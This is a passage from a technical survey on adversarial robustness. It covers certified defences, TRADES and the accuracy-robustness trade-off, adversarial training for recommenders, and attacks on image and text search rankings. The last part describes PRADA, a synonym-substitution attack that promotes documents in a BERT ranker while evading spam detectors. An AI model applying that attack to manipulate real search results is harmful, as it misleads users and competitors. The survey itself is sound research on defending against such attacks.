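Another option is to delete most of the input at random. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, defend against an attacker who may change up to ρ pixels by any amount. Their method keeps a random k of the image's d pixels, removes the rest, and takes a vote over many such selections.

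If none of the kept pixels is among those the attacker changed, the original and altered images look identical after removal, and the network must give both the same label. The class probabilities can therefore differ by at most the chance that the selection includes an altered pixel:

Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k)/C(d, k)

Here C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. For an MNIST digit with d = 784, k = 45 and ρ = 8, Δ is 0.38, so if a class wins more than 88% of the selections, no change to eight pixels can alter the prediction. Even a class that wins every selection can be certified against changes to at most 11 pixels, because Δ exceeds one half when ρ = 12.

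Keeping more pixels makes each selection easier to classify but also more likely to include an altered pixel. On MNIST, keeping k = 45 pixels gave 96.7% clean accuracy and a median certificate of eight pixels, while k = 100 gave 98.75% and four pixels. The strongest attack that Levine and Feizi tried on the k = 45 model had to change a median of 31 pixels, so the true median robustness lies between 8 and 31 pixels. On ImageNet, keeping 1,000 of 50,176 pixels gave a median certificate of 16 pixels and reduced clean accuracy from about 76% to 61%.

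A competing method replaced pixels with random colours instead of removing them, and its median certificates covered changes to only four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet. With random colours, the network cannot distinguish genuine pixels from replaced ones. Levine and Feizi mark removed pixels with a value that no real colour can have, so the network can use only the genuine ones. They calculate that, for images of ImageNet size, this more than doubles the information each altered copy carries about the original, for the same strength of guarantee.

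## TRADES and the trade-off between accuracy and robustness

Most of the defences described so far lower clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, adversarial training lowered it by about eight points in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, and certified training usually lowers it far more. Researchers disagree about whether this loss is unavoidable, a result of too little data, or a fault of the training algorithms. Whatever the cause, TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, lets the designer choose how much clean accuracy to give up.

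### A task where no classifier can have both

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) describes an artificial task in which the trade-off is provably unavoidable. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1 and has one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. It also has many weak features (for example, 10,000), which are independent normal variables with variance 1. Their mean is η for class +1 and −η for class −1, where η is small (for example, 0.03).

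A single weak feature predicts the label barely better than chance. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker allowed to shift every feature by 0.06 can move that mean to −0.03, which reduces accuracy to about 0.1%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

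Combining the features more cleverly does not help. The attacker can leave the strong feature of a +1 example unchanged and shift only the weak features, which then look exactly like those of a −1 example. If the strong feature is correct, the attacked example looks like an unaltered −1 example whose strong feature is wrong, so the classifier has to give both the same answer. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, it must get some of those −1 examples right, and it then gets the same share of the attacked +1 examples wrong. Because examples with a correct strong feature are 19 times as common as those with a wrong one, a classifier with clean error δ has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 99% it is 19%.

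More data cannot change this result, so no classifier can avoid the trade-off on this task. Tsipras and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to features weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training ignored features below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on only the well-correlated features also produced a robust classifier, and adding more features raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. These results make the mechanism plausible for real images but do not prove that every accurate image classifier must depend on fragile features.

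### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, based TRADES on a simple identity. Robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed version, including the original, gets the wrong label. Each of these inputs belongs to one of two groups. Either the model already gets the original wrong, which is natural error, or it gets the original right but some allowed change makes it wrong, which is boundary error. The groups do not overlap, so

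robust error = natural error + boundary error

In the AutoAttack results, the public CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of 12.86% and a boundary error of at least 43.10%, which add up to a robust error of at least 55.96%.

Reducing natural error can increase boundary error, and vice versa. Zhang and colleagues give an example where the input is a number between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is lower.

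### The TRADES loss

Gradient descent cannot minimize these error rates directly, because a small change in the weights usually leaves the number of errors unchanged. Zhang and colleagues replace each error rate with a smooth loss. With two classes, a network gives an input x a score f(x), whose sign is the predicted label. An altered version x′ gets a different label when f(x) · f(x′) is negative. Take the loss

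φ(a) = log₂(1 + exp(−a))

which is positive everywhere, equals 1 at a = 0, and exceeds 1 when a is negative. If some allowed change flips the label, the largest value of φ(f(x) · f(x′)/λ) is therefore more than 1, for any positive constant λ. Averaged over all inputs, this largest value is at least the boundary error. Replacing the natural error with a smooth loss as well gives an upper bound on the robust error.

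Zhang and colleagues prove that no better bound of this form holds for every data distribution, but the bound can still be loose on a particular dataset. When they trained a network to distinguish MNIST 1s from 3s, the bound was about 1.2%, while the measured robust error was 0.6%.

For more than two classes, they use cross-entropy for both parts:

minimize the average of [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

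Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities, and β = 1/λ is the weight the designer chooses. The accuracy term L(f(x), y) compares the prediction on the unaltered image with the label, and the stability term compares that prediction with the one on the altered image. The proof covers only two classes, so this multiclass version is a heuristic based on it.

Training repeats these steps:

1. Add a tiny amount of random noise to each image. Without it, the attack would start where the two predictions agree exactly and the gradient is zero.
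2. Take ten PGD steps that increase the disagreement between the two predictions, projecting back into the perturbation set after each step.
3. Change the weights to lower the accuracy term plus β times the stability term.

Mądry and colleagues instead minimize L(f(x′), y), which compares the label only with the prediction on the altered image. This trains the network to give the correct label to the worst version of each image. TRADES separates this goal into accuracy on the original image and consistent predictions on nearby ones. If a network gives the same wrong prediction for every allowed version of an image, an attacker cannot create any disagreement, so only the accuracy term pushes the network towards the correct label.

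Setting β to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large β favours a network that gives the same output for every input. The stability term does not use the label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images.

### Clean and robust accuracy at different weights

Zhang and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and attacked it with 20-step PGD at a limit of 0.031, just under 8/255. These are five of the results:

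| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Measured boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.78% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% | 46.41% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.33% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.00% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.08% |

As β rises, each additional point of accuracy under attack comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and adds 18 points under attack, while raising it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and adds only six. On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, clean accuracy varied by only a quarter of a point across the whole range of β.

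With a larger network, TRADES compares as follows with the model of Mądry and colleagues. The AutoAttack figures are from Croce and Hein.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | not reported |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 53.08% |

At β = 6, TRADES has 2.2 points more natural error than the older model but 11.3 points less boundary error under AutoAttack. The new loss may not explain all of the difference, because Rice and colleagues found that the 2017 loss does about as well with early stopping. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) ran a better test in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, training both methods in the same way. The 2017 method had 83.51% clean accuracy and 43.51% under ten-step PGD, compared with 84.46% and 48.58% for TRADES at β = 6.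 TRADES was better on both measures, so at least part of the older method's drop in accuracy came from its training loss.

Later record-setting models kept the TRADES loss, including those of Bartoldson and colleagues, who set β to 5.

### The distance between image classes

Yang and colleagues argue that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They found that the closest two images with different labels in the CIFAR-10 training set are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, almost seven times the usual attack limit of 0.031. In SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, the closest such pair is 0.094 apart, excluding three duplicate or very noisy images.

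If every two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r by assigning each input to the nearest class. The changed input is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r would be 0.106. Yang and colleagues point out that the artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues does not meet this condition, because its classes overlap. The proof for that task also requires an attack limit at least as large as the distance between the class means, while typical limits for images are much smaller than the distance between classes.

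But the measurement covers only a finite set of images, whereas the nearest-class classifier depends on every image that could belong to each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. This limitation is serious because separation within a dataset does not rule out an unavoidable trade-off in the distribution it came from. Even a sample from the artificial task would look well separated. Two examples in that task differ in 10,000 independent weak features, and the largest of these differences is usually several units. Among 60,000 examples, the closest pair with opposite labels would typically be more than 4 apart, compared with an attack limit of 0.06. A classifier could memorise that sample and be accurate and robust on it, but no classifier could be both on new examples.

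Distance in pixel values also does not determine what an image shows. The nearest-class classifier could still return the original labels for attacked images like those that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid, and so count as robust, even where people would now see a different animal. This limits how much robust accuracy is desirable at 8/255, but it does not explain why clean accuracy falls.

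The networks that Yang and colleagues trained are stronger evidence for their view. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.84% of unaltered training images and about 93% of attacked ones, but only 83.51% of unaltered test images and 43.51% of attacked ones. A network of this size can therefore be both accurate and robust on images it has seen. This counts against Nakkiran's explanation that the networks are too simple to represent a robust and accurate classifier, and suggests that the difficulty is in generalising to new images.

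Yang and colleagues added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, to improve generalisation. Dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES at β = 3 on SVHN from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. On CIFAR-10 at β = 6, clean accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy under attack rose from 48.58% to 52.32%. These gains came from the same labelled data, so they support the claim that the algorithm causes part of the trade-off.

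### How correct data can make a model worse

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) attribute the trade-off to limited data. They assume that allowed changes to an input never alter the correct answer, so a perfect robust model exists. They show that training on altered inputs can still increase error on unaltered ones.

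Their simplest example is a linear model with three weights, trained on a single input, (0, 0, 1). This input determines only the third weight. Like many learning methods, the procedure finds the smallest weights that fit the data, so it sets the first two to zero. Suppose their true values are 1 and 0. If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct answer, 1, the first two weights must sum to 1, and the smallest solution is 0.5 for each. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to 0.5, but the error in the second rises from 0 to 0.5. The model's average squared error goes up if the variance of the second feature is more than three times that of the first. The problem disappears with enough further data to determine every weight.

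On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrinks as the labelled training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues had reported that adversarial training can help clean accuracy when data are scarce, especially on MNIST, but hurts it on larger training sets. The two findings may be compatible, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues (2020) that, for a weak attacker, the gap can first grow and then shrink to zero as data increase. For a strong attacker, whose changes alter the true answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data.

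Their remedy is robust self-training, a method from 2019. It trains an ordinary network on the labelled images, uses it to label many unlabelled ones, and then trains a robust network on both sets. For noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, they prove that the robust model's clean error is no higher than the ordinary model's and that its robust error equals its clean error. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) explains why guessed labels can be good enough. In its toy problem, an ordinary model needs only a few labelled points to predict the rest well, while a robust model needs many more points to learn the local detail.

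Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255.

| Training | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% / 55.4% | 89.7% / 63.1% |

Both robust methods improved on both measures, as the limited-data explanation predicts. Ordinary training also benefits from the extra images, so the robust models should be compared with its new clean accuracy of 96.4%. The gap in clean accuracy fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES. Limited data explains a substantial part of the trade-off, but half a million more images did not remove it. The gain in robustness also persists under stronger attacks. A similar 2019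 model by Carmon and colleagues, which uses the TRADES loss and the same source of unlabelled images, has 89.69% clean accuracy and 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Generated images and better features

Image generators can supply far more training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) reached 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with images from a diffusion model and no outside dataset. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used a diffusion model's internal features as well as its images. During adversarial training, the classifier was rewarded when its features for an attacked image could be mapped onto the diffusion model's features for the same image.

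The table gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255. WRN is a wide residual network and ViT a vision transformer.

| Generated images | Network | Without diffusion features | With diffusion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | WRN-34-10 | 84.62% / 55.27% | 89.18% / 57.71% |
| 1 million | WRN-28-10 | 91.12% / 63.35% | 92.32% / 64.09% |
| 20 million | WRN-28-10 | 92.44% / 67.31% | 93.17% / 67.86% |
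| 50 million | ViT-B/2 | 94.35% / 71.31% | 95.13% / 72.03% |

Clean and robust accuracy rise together down the table, although the networks and training times also change. These gains suggest that the training algorithm, rather than a shortage of data, limits accuracy. The diffusion model learned from the same CIFAR-10 training set, so its images contain no new observations. The original images must already have held information that ordinary adversarial training failed to use. The first row is the clearest case, since clean accuracy rises by 4.6 points without any additional training images for the classifier.

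### What remains of the gap

The loss in clean accuracy has shrunk but not disappeared. In 2026, Bunzel compared robust CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same architecture. At an attack limit of 8/255, no robust model matched the clean accuracy of its ordinary counterpart, and the directly matched pairs differed by 4.8 to 7.8 points. Boundary error is now much larger than natural error. The best model of Huang and colleagues has a natural error of 4.87% and a boundary error of 23.10% at 8/255, though its boundary error falls to 3.39% at 2/255.

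Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest a geometric reason for the remaining vulnerability. They started from random noise, adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence, and measured how many independent directions such images vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, while natural images of one class vary in only about 10 to 20, depending on the measure. If the images a network classifies as cats vary in almost every direction, any picture of a dog is likely to be close to one of them.

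Across 18 trained networks, those with lower-dimensional classes tended to be more robust, but even the most robust accepted vastly more images than people would. These results suggest that current training allows networks to give confident answers to images unlike any natural one. They do not imply that accuracy and robustness must conflict. The link between dimension and robustness in these networks is a correlation, so it does not show that reducing the dimension would by itself make a network robust.

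Recent theory supports different explanations of the trade-off under different assumptions. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, published in October 2026, builds on a proof that the best robust classifier approaches one with the lowest possible clean error as the attack limit shrinks to zero. If the set of available classifiers is rich enough, any unavoidable loss of clean accuracy therefore also shrinks to zero, but the proof does not determine how large that loss is at an attack limit of 8/255.

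*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) studies a simple model in which some examples have a useful feature weaker than the attack limit, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. Including more of these hard examples in adversarial training raises clean accuracy on similar test examples but lowers robust accuracy on them. The trade-off could therefore be unavoidable for some images in a dataset and absent for others.

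An accurate and robust classifier may also exist but be too hard to find. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes learning problems in which the data suffice to identify a robust classifier, and an efficient algorithm can find a non-robust one. But the robust one cannot be found by any efficient algorithm in the broad class that learns only from statistical averages over the data. Collecting more data would not remove this computational obstacle. Nobody has shown that image classification is such a problem.

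## Adversarial personalised ranking: an adversarial loss for recommendations

The defences described so far protect classifiers, which label each input separately. Search engines and recommender systems use ranking models, which score every document or product for a particular query or user, then sort by score. Adversarial Personalized Ranking (APR) brought adversarial training to recommender systems in 2018. It perturbs the model's parameters rather than its input. Training with these perturbations usually improves recommendations, but the perturbations do not correspond to anything an outside attacker can do.

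### Scores, lists and metrics

Suppose a search engine gives five documents, A to E, the scores 4.1, 3.6, 2.9, 2.2 and 0.8, and only B and D are relevant to the query. The reciprocal rank is one divided by the position of the first relevant document, here 1/2. Its average over many queries is the mean reciprocal rank (MRR). A second metric, normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), counts every relevant document but gives less credit to lower positions:

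DCG = sum over relevant documents of 1/log₂(1 + position)

B contributes 0.63 and D contributes 0.43, for a total of 1.06. The best possible order puts B and D first and second, for a total of 1.63, so nDCG is 1.06/1.63 = 0.65. Both metrics measure effectiveness, the quality of a ranking on unaltered documents.

If the owner of E edits it so that its score rises to 5, E moves from last place to first. The other four documents each drop one place, although their text and scores are unchanged. The reciprocal rank falls to 0.33 and nDCG to 0.54. If E overtakes only D, the reciprocal rank stays at 0.5 and nDCG falls only to 0.62. E needs 1.4 more points to pass D but 3.3 to pass A, so how large an attack must be to succeed depends on the competing documents as well as the one that changes.

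In their 2025 survey *Robust Neural Information Retrieval*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues define robustness by the stability of the first K results, because clicks drop sharply further down the list. They describe the usual two-stage design of a search engine. A fast retriever, which typically converts queries and documents into vectors separately, picks a small set of candidates from millions of documents. A slower reranker then reads the query together with each candidate and sets the final order. The retriever must therefore select the document an attacker wants to promote before the reranker can place it near the top.

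Ranking models can learn from three kinds of loss, which *Revisiting BPR* (Milogradskii, Lashinin and colleagues, 2024) describes for recommenders. A pointwise loss compares each score with a target value. A pairwise loss penalises the model when a worse item outscores a better one. A listwise loss is computed over the whole list, so it can give more weight to mistakes at the top, but it takes more computation.

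### The Bayesian personalised ranking loss

Recommenders often learn from clicks, purchases or visits, which show what a user chose but not what they disliked. In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) proposed Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), a pairwise loss for such data. It assumes that users prefer items they have chosen over items they have not.

The usual model is matrix factorisation. It stores an embedding, a list of learned numbers, for each user and each item. The score of item i for user u is the inner product of their embeddings, p_u · q_i. For a chosen item i and another item j, the loss is

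BPR loss = −ln σ(p_u · q_i − p_u · q_j)

where σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)). This is the two-class cross-entropy loss, with the question "does this user prefer i to j?" in place of an image.

### The worst small change to the embeddings

He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, asked whether BPR models have the same weakness as image classifiers. A recommender's input is a pair of identity numbers, and changing user 17 to user 18 produces a different person, not a slightly altered one. They therefore looked for the most harmful small change Δ to the embeddings Θ:

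Δ = the change of length at most ε that maximizes BPR loss(Θ + Δ)

The limit applies separately to each user's and each item's embedding. He and colleagues approximate the worst change with one step, as in FGSM, but they scale the gradient Γ to length ε instead of keeping only its signs:

Δ = ε · Γ/‖Γ‖

For an example with two-number embeddings, let the user's be (2, 0), the chosen item's (1.5, 1) and the other item's (0.5, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, so the chosen item leads by 2. With ε = 0.5, the step moves the user to (1.5, 0) and both items to (1, 1). Both scores are now 1.5, and the loss has risen from 0.13 to 0.69. The step is close to the worst change, but an exact search within the same limits finds one that puts the other item 0.06 ahead.

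APR adds the loss after this change to the ordinary loss:

APR loss = BPR loss(Θ) + λ · BPR loss(Θ + Δ)

Here λ sets the weight of the adversarial term. He and colleagues used ε = 0.5 and λ = 1 on all their datasets. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Train the embeddings with the ordinary BPR loss until they have mostly converged.
2. Draw a user, an item they chose and an item they did not choose.
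3. Compute the one-step change Δ for the three embeddings.
4. Hold Δ fixed and update the embeddings to lower the APR loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until results on held-out data stop improving.

He and colleagues begin with ordinary training because they consider the perturbations useful only once the model starts to overfit.

### Gains on unaltered data

He et al. tested APR on business reviews from Yelp, saved images from Pinterest and check-ins from the social network Gowalla. Each dataset contains 0.7 to 1.5 million interactions, covering less than 0.3% of the possible user-item pairs. For each user, they held out one interaction, the latest where dates were available, and ranked all the items that the user had not chosen in the training data.

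The table gives the hit ratio, which is the share of users whose held-out item appears in their first 100 recommendations, and then nDCG for the same 100 positions. CDAE and NeuMF are neural recommenders, and IRGAN trains a recommender against a second model that generates items.

| Method | Yelp | Pinterest | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items | 0.074 / 0.017 | 0.049 / 0.012 | 0.156 / 0.043 |
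| Matrix factorisation, BPR | 0.172 / 0.042 | 0.340 / 0.089 | 0.507 / 0.188 |
| CDAE | 0.173 / 0.041 | 0.350 / 0.087 | 0.548 / 0.201 |
| IRGAN | 0.177 / 0.047 | 0.336 / 0.090 | 0.518 / 0.202 |
| NeuMF | 0.182 / 0.045 | 0.353 / 0.093 | 0.564 / 0.214 |
| Matrix factorisation, APR | 0.189 / 0.047 | 0.360 / 0.094 | 0.576 / 0.221 |

Averaged over both metrics and lists of 50 and 100 items, APR beat BPR by 11.2% and NeuMF by 2.9%. Extra training time does not explain the difference from BPR, because another 1,000 passes of ordinary training brought little improvement. APR improved models with larger embeddings more than those with small ones, which fits the idea that it reduces overfitting.

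Later tests confirmed that APR improves accuracy, but the gains varied widely. In *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings*, Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues (2020) found that APR raised nDCG over the first ten recommendations by 19% on LastFM music data but by only 3% on MovieLens film ratings. In *Understanding the Effects of Adversarial Personalized Ranking Optimization Method on Recommendation Quality*, Anelli, Deldjoo and colleagues (2021) found gains of 3.15% on a smaller MovieLens dataset and 4.63% on Amazon ratings.

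APR's measured gain also depends on the strength of the BPR baseline. Milogradskii and colleagues found that some public implementations of BPR perform up to 50% worse than the original. On a large MovieLens dataset, they replaced a single penalty on large embeddings with three separate ones and selected harder unchosen items for training. Together, these changes raised BPR's nDCG by 9.5%, almost as much as APR's average gain in 2018. In the APR experiments, He and colleagues had tuned one penalty and drawn the unchosen items at random, so APR might have improved less on a better-tuned baseline.

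APR and harder training items may work partly by the same mechanism. The BPR gradient for a pair is proportional to 1 − σ(lead), so pairs the model already orders correctly contribute little. In the two-number example, this factor is 0.12 before the perturbation and 0.50 after. In the 2021 experiments on Amazon ratings, the factor soon fell below 0.01 for more than 85% of training pairs under ordinary BPR. The adversarial term kept most of its gradients large, so the model continued to learn from pairs that contributed almost nothing under BPR.

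The same mechanism can favour popular items. The most popular 20% of the Amazon products received 57% of the ratings, so training often uses them as the chosen item and pushes their scores up. Training picks the unchosen item uniformly at random from the whole catalogue, so it pushes popular products down no more often than others. APR makes both pushes stronger. On Amazon, the average number of ratings per recommended product rose by 23%, and the share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's first 50 recommendations fell from 99.4% to 90.6%. On the small MovieLens dataset, these measures barely changed. In the 2020 experiments, APR narrowed the first ten recommendations more, reducing the number of different items by 38% on LastFM and 34% on MovieLens.

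### Behaviour under perturbation

He and colleagues also applied the one-step change to finished models. These are the relative falls in nDCG:

| Dataset | ε = 0.5, BPR | ε = 0.5, APR | ε = 2, BPR | ε = 2, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 22.1% | 4.7% | 63.8% | 31.0% |
| Pinterest | 9.5% | 2.6% | 55.7% | 23.4% |
| Gowalla | 26.3% | 2.9% | 78.0% | 29.2% |

Random changes do far less harm. On Gowalla with ε = 0.4, they lowered the BPR model's nDCG by 1.6%, compared with 21.2% for the one-step change.

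Some of APR's apparent robustness may come from the length of its embeddings. He and colleagues found that APR makes the embeddings longer, so a perturbation of fixed length has less effect. Doubling all three embeddings in the two-number example multiplies every score by four and leaves the ranking unchanged. The one-step attack with ε = 0.5 then leaves the chosen item 3.5 points ahead instead of tied. Setting ε in proportion to the length of the embeddings would remove this advantage. As He and colleagues point out, scaling the embeddings cannot explain the better recommendations on unaltered data, because it does not change the order of any list.

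Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues attacked the embeddings with PGD and a similar multi-step method. On LastFM, the APR model's nDCG fell from 0.242 to 0.215 under the one-step attack, but to about 0.10 under the multi-step attacks, averaged over different numbers of steps. The BPR model's nDCG fell from 0.203 to 0.122 under the one-step attack and to about 0.01 under the multi-step attacks.

They conclude that multi-step attacks are much stronger than one-step attacks for the same ε, but ε limits different things in the two cases. The one-step change has total length ε, while the multi-step attacks may change each number in an embedding by up to ε, which allows a total length of 8ε with 64 numbers per embedding. Each step has length ε/4, so 25 steps can cover 6.25ε. They found that 25 steps with ε = 0.1, which can cover 0.625, did about as much harm as one step with ε = 0.5, so much of the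 advantage probably comes from making larger changes. APR still did much better than BPR under the same multi-step attacks.

### Why this is not a defence against outsiders

Someone who wants to promote a product can edit its description or image, or create fake users who rate it highly. They cannot add a chosen vector to the product's embedding unless they already have access to the model, in which case they could change the rankings directly. Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues state that their perturbations do not represent an intruder altering the parameters, and suggest that similar changes could happen by accident when a system updates its embeddings for new users or products.

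Fake ratings change embeddings because the model trains on them. *IndirectAD* (2025) and *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (2026) study this type of attack, known as data poisoning. The resulting changes can exceed ε and affect many users and items at once. Even for changes within ε, APR offers no security guarantee, because it trains only against a one-step attack. Its main proven use is as a regulariser, a training term that reduces overfitting, though *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023) argues that this benefit also lacks a theoretical explanation.

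*Adversarial Training Towards Robust Multimedia Recommender System* (2018) moves the perturbation closer to something an attacker controls. Its method, AMR, trains a recommender to resist changes to the product images it uses. According to *From Intrinsic to Counterfactual* (2021), AMR perturbs the features that describe an image, not the pixels. A seller can alter the pixels but can change the features only through the network that computes them, so AMR may train against some changes that no altered image could produce.

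One-step adversarial training with FGSM has also improved the results of BERT-based text retrievers on familiar and unfamiliar collections and on queries with typos. FGSM changes vectors rather than words, and a change to a vector need not correspond to any real edit. As with APR, better results do not show that the retriever can withstand a deliberately altered document.

*Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (2025) instead generated an adversarial document for each of 7,000 relevant documents and trained a retriever to treat the adversarial ones as irrelevant. The success rate of an attack aimed at first place fell by only 7.9% in relative terms, and average nDCG over the first ten results rose by 0.002.

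### Image search, where the attacker changes the input

Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, study an attacker who does control the input. In a shop that finds products by image, a seller could alter the picture of their own product to promote it, or someone could alter a competitor's picture to demote it. A network converts every image into an embedding, and the shop ranks products by their distance from the query image. To promote a candidate c, the attack uses PGD to change its pixels, each by at most ε, so as to minimize

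sum over queries q and other products x of max(0, d(q, c) − d(q, x))

where d is the distance between embeddings. A term is positive whenever another product is closer to the query than c, so the sum reaches zero when c ranks first for every chosen query.

When Zhou and colleagues trained directly on such attacks, the training loss diverged. They instead trained on images altered to move their embeddings as far as possible from their original positions, in any direction. A pairwise loss trains the network to keep an altered query closer to an altered matching image than to an altered non-matching one. This addresses both promotion and demotion, because both attacks have to move an embedding. With Euclidean distance, if no allowed change can move c's embedding by more than s, its distance from a query can change by at most s, so c cannot overtake a product that is closer to the query by more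 than s. An upper bound on s would make this a certificate, but PGD finds only a lower bound.

The table gives the average positions of images after attacks aimed at a single query. A position of 0% is the top of the list and 100% is the bottom. The promoted images started at about 50% and the demoted ones at about 2%. Clean accuracy here is the share of unaltered queries whose first result is correct. Stanford Online Products contains 120,000 photographs of products sold on eBay.

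| Dataset and pixel limit | Model | Clean accuracy | After promotion | After demotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Defended | 98.3% | 30.7% | 7.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 88.8% | 1.3% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | Defended | 79.6% | 32.5% | 11.2% |
| Online Products, 0.01 | Ordinary | 63.1% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Online Products, 0.01 | Defended | 46.4% | 7.5% | 66.4% |
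| Online Products, 0.03 | Ordinary | 63.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Online Products, 0.03 | Defended | 46.4% | 0.7% | 91.7% |

The defence works well on the small grey images of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, though it lowers clean accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by nine points. On real product photographs, it lowers clean accuracy by almost 17 points and gives little protection at a perturbation limit of 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. Average positions are also a poor measure of what happens at the top of the list. In a shop with 10,000 products, an average of 0.7% is about 70th place, and some of the attacks behind that average may have reached the first page.

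These attacks assume full access to the network, which an ordinary seller would not have. On MNIST, images altered to attack a small network reached an average position of 31.3% on an 18-layer network, compared with 2.2% for images altered to attack the larger network itself. The same group's sequel, *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021), identifies problems with the 2020 defence, tries to fix them, and describes defence in this area as still mostly unexplored.

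## CertDR: certifying the top of a search ranking

Web publishers can edit their pages to raise their position in search results, which is called search engine optimisation (SEO). White-hat SEO follows the search engine's rules and may improve the page, while black-hat SEO exploits weaknesses in the ranking to lift pages higher than they deserve. CertDR, a 2022 defence, addresses one black-hat technique, replacing words with synonyms. For some queries, it can prove that no such replacement would move a document from outside the top K results into them.

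### Synonym attacks on search rankings

Older black-hat techniques are crude. Term spamming fills a page with query words, and link spamming creates links that make a page look important. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that spam detectors can recognise term spamming from unusual word frequencies. A page still reads almost normally if its author has only swapped some words for synonyms.

*PRADA* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the word substitution ranking attack, which promotes a chosen document for a chosen query by replacing some of the document's words with synonyms. The attacker sees only the order of the results, not the ranking model's scores or parameters. PRADA changes at most 50 words in a full document or 20 in a short passage.

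They attacked a BERT ranker on MS MARCO, a benchmark built from real Bing queries. Its documents average 1,129 words and its passages 58. For each of 200 queries, they took the first 100 candidates and attacked nine of them, one from each band of ten positions from 11 to 100. The attack succeeded on 96.7% of documents, changing 4.0% of the words on average, and on 91.4% of passages, changing 7.8%.

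Repeating query words in the text worked about as well, with success rates of 93.1% and 99.5%, but it was much easier to notice. Depending on its threshold, a spam detector flagged 81.0% to 99.4% of the documents with repeated words, compared with 7.1% to 19.2% of PRADA's. Human judges thought 85% of PRADA's documents were unaltered, compared with 88% of the originals and 6% of the documents with repeated words. However, PRADA's synonyms did not always preserve the meaning. The judges gave its documents an average of 1.37 on a scale from 0 to 2, where 2 means fully consistent with the original.

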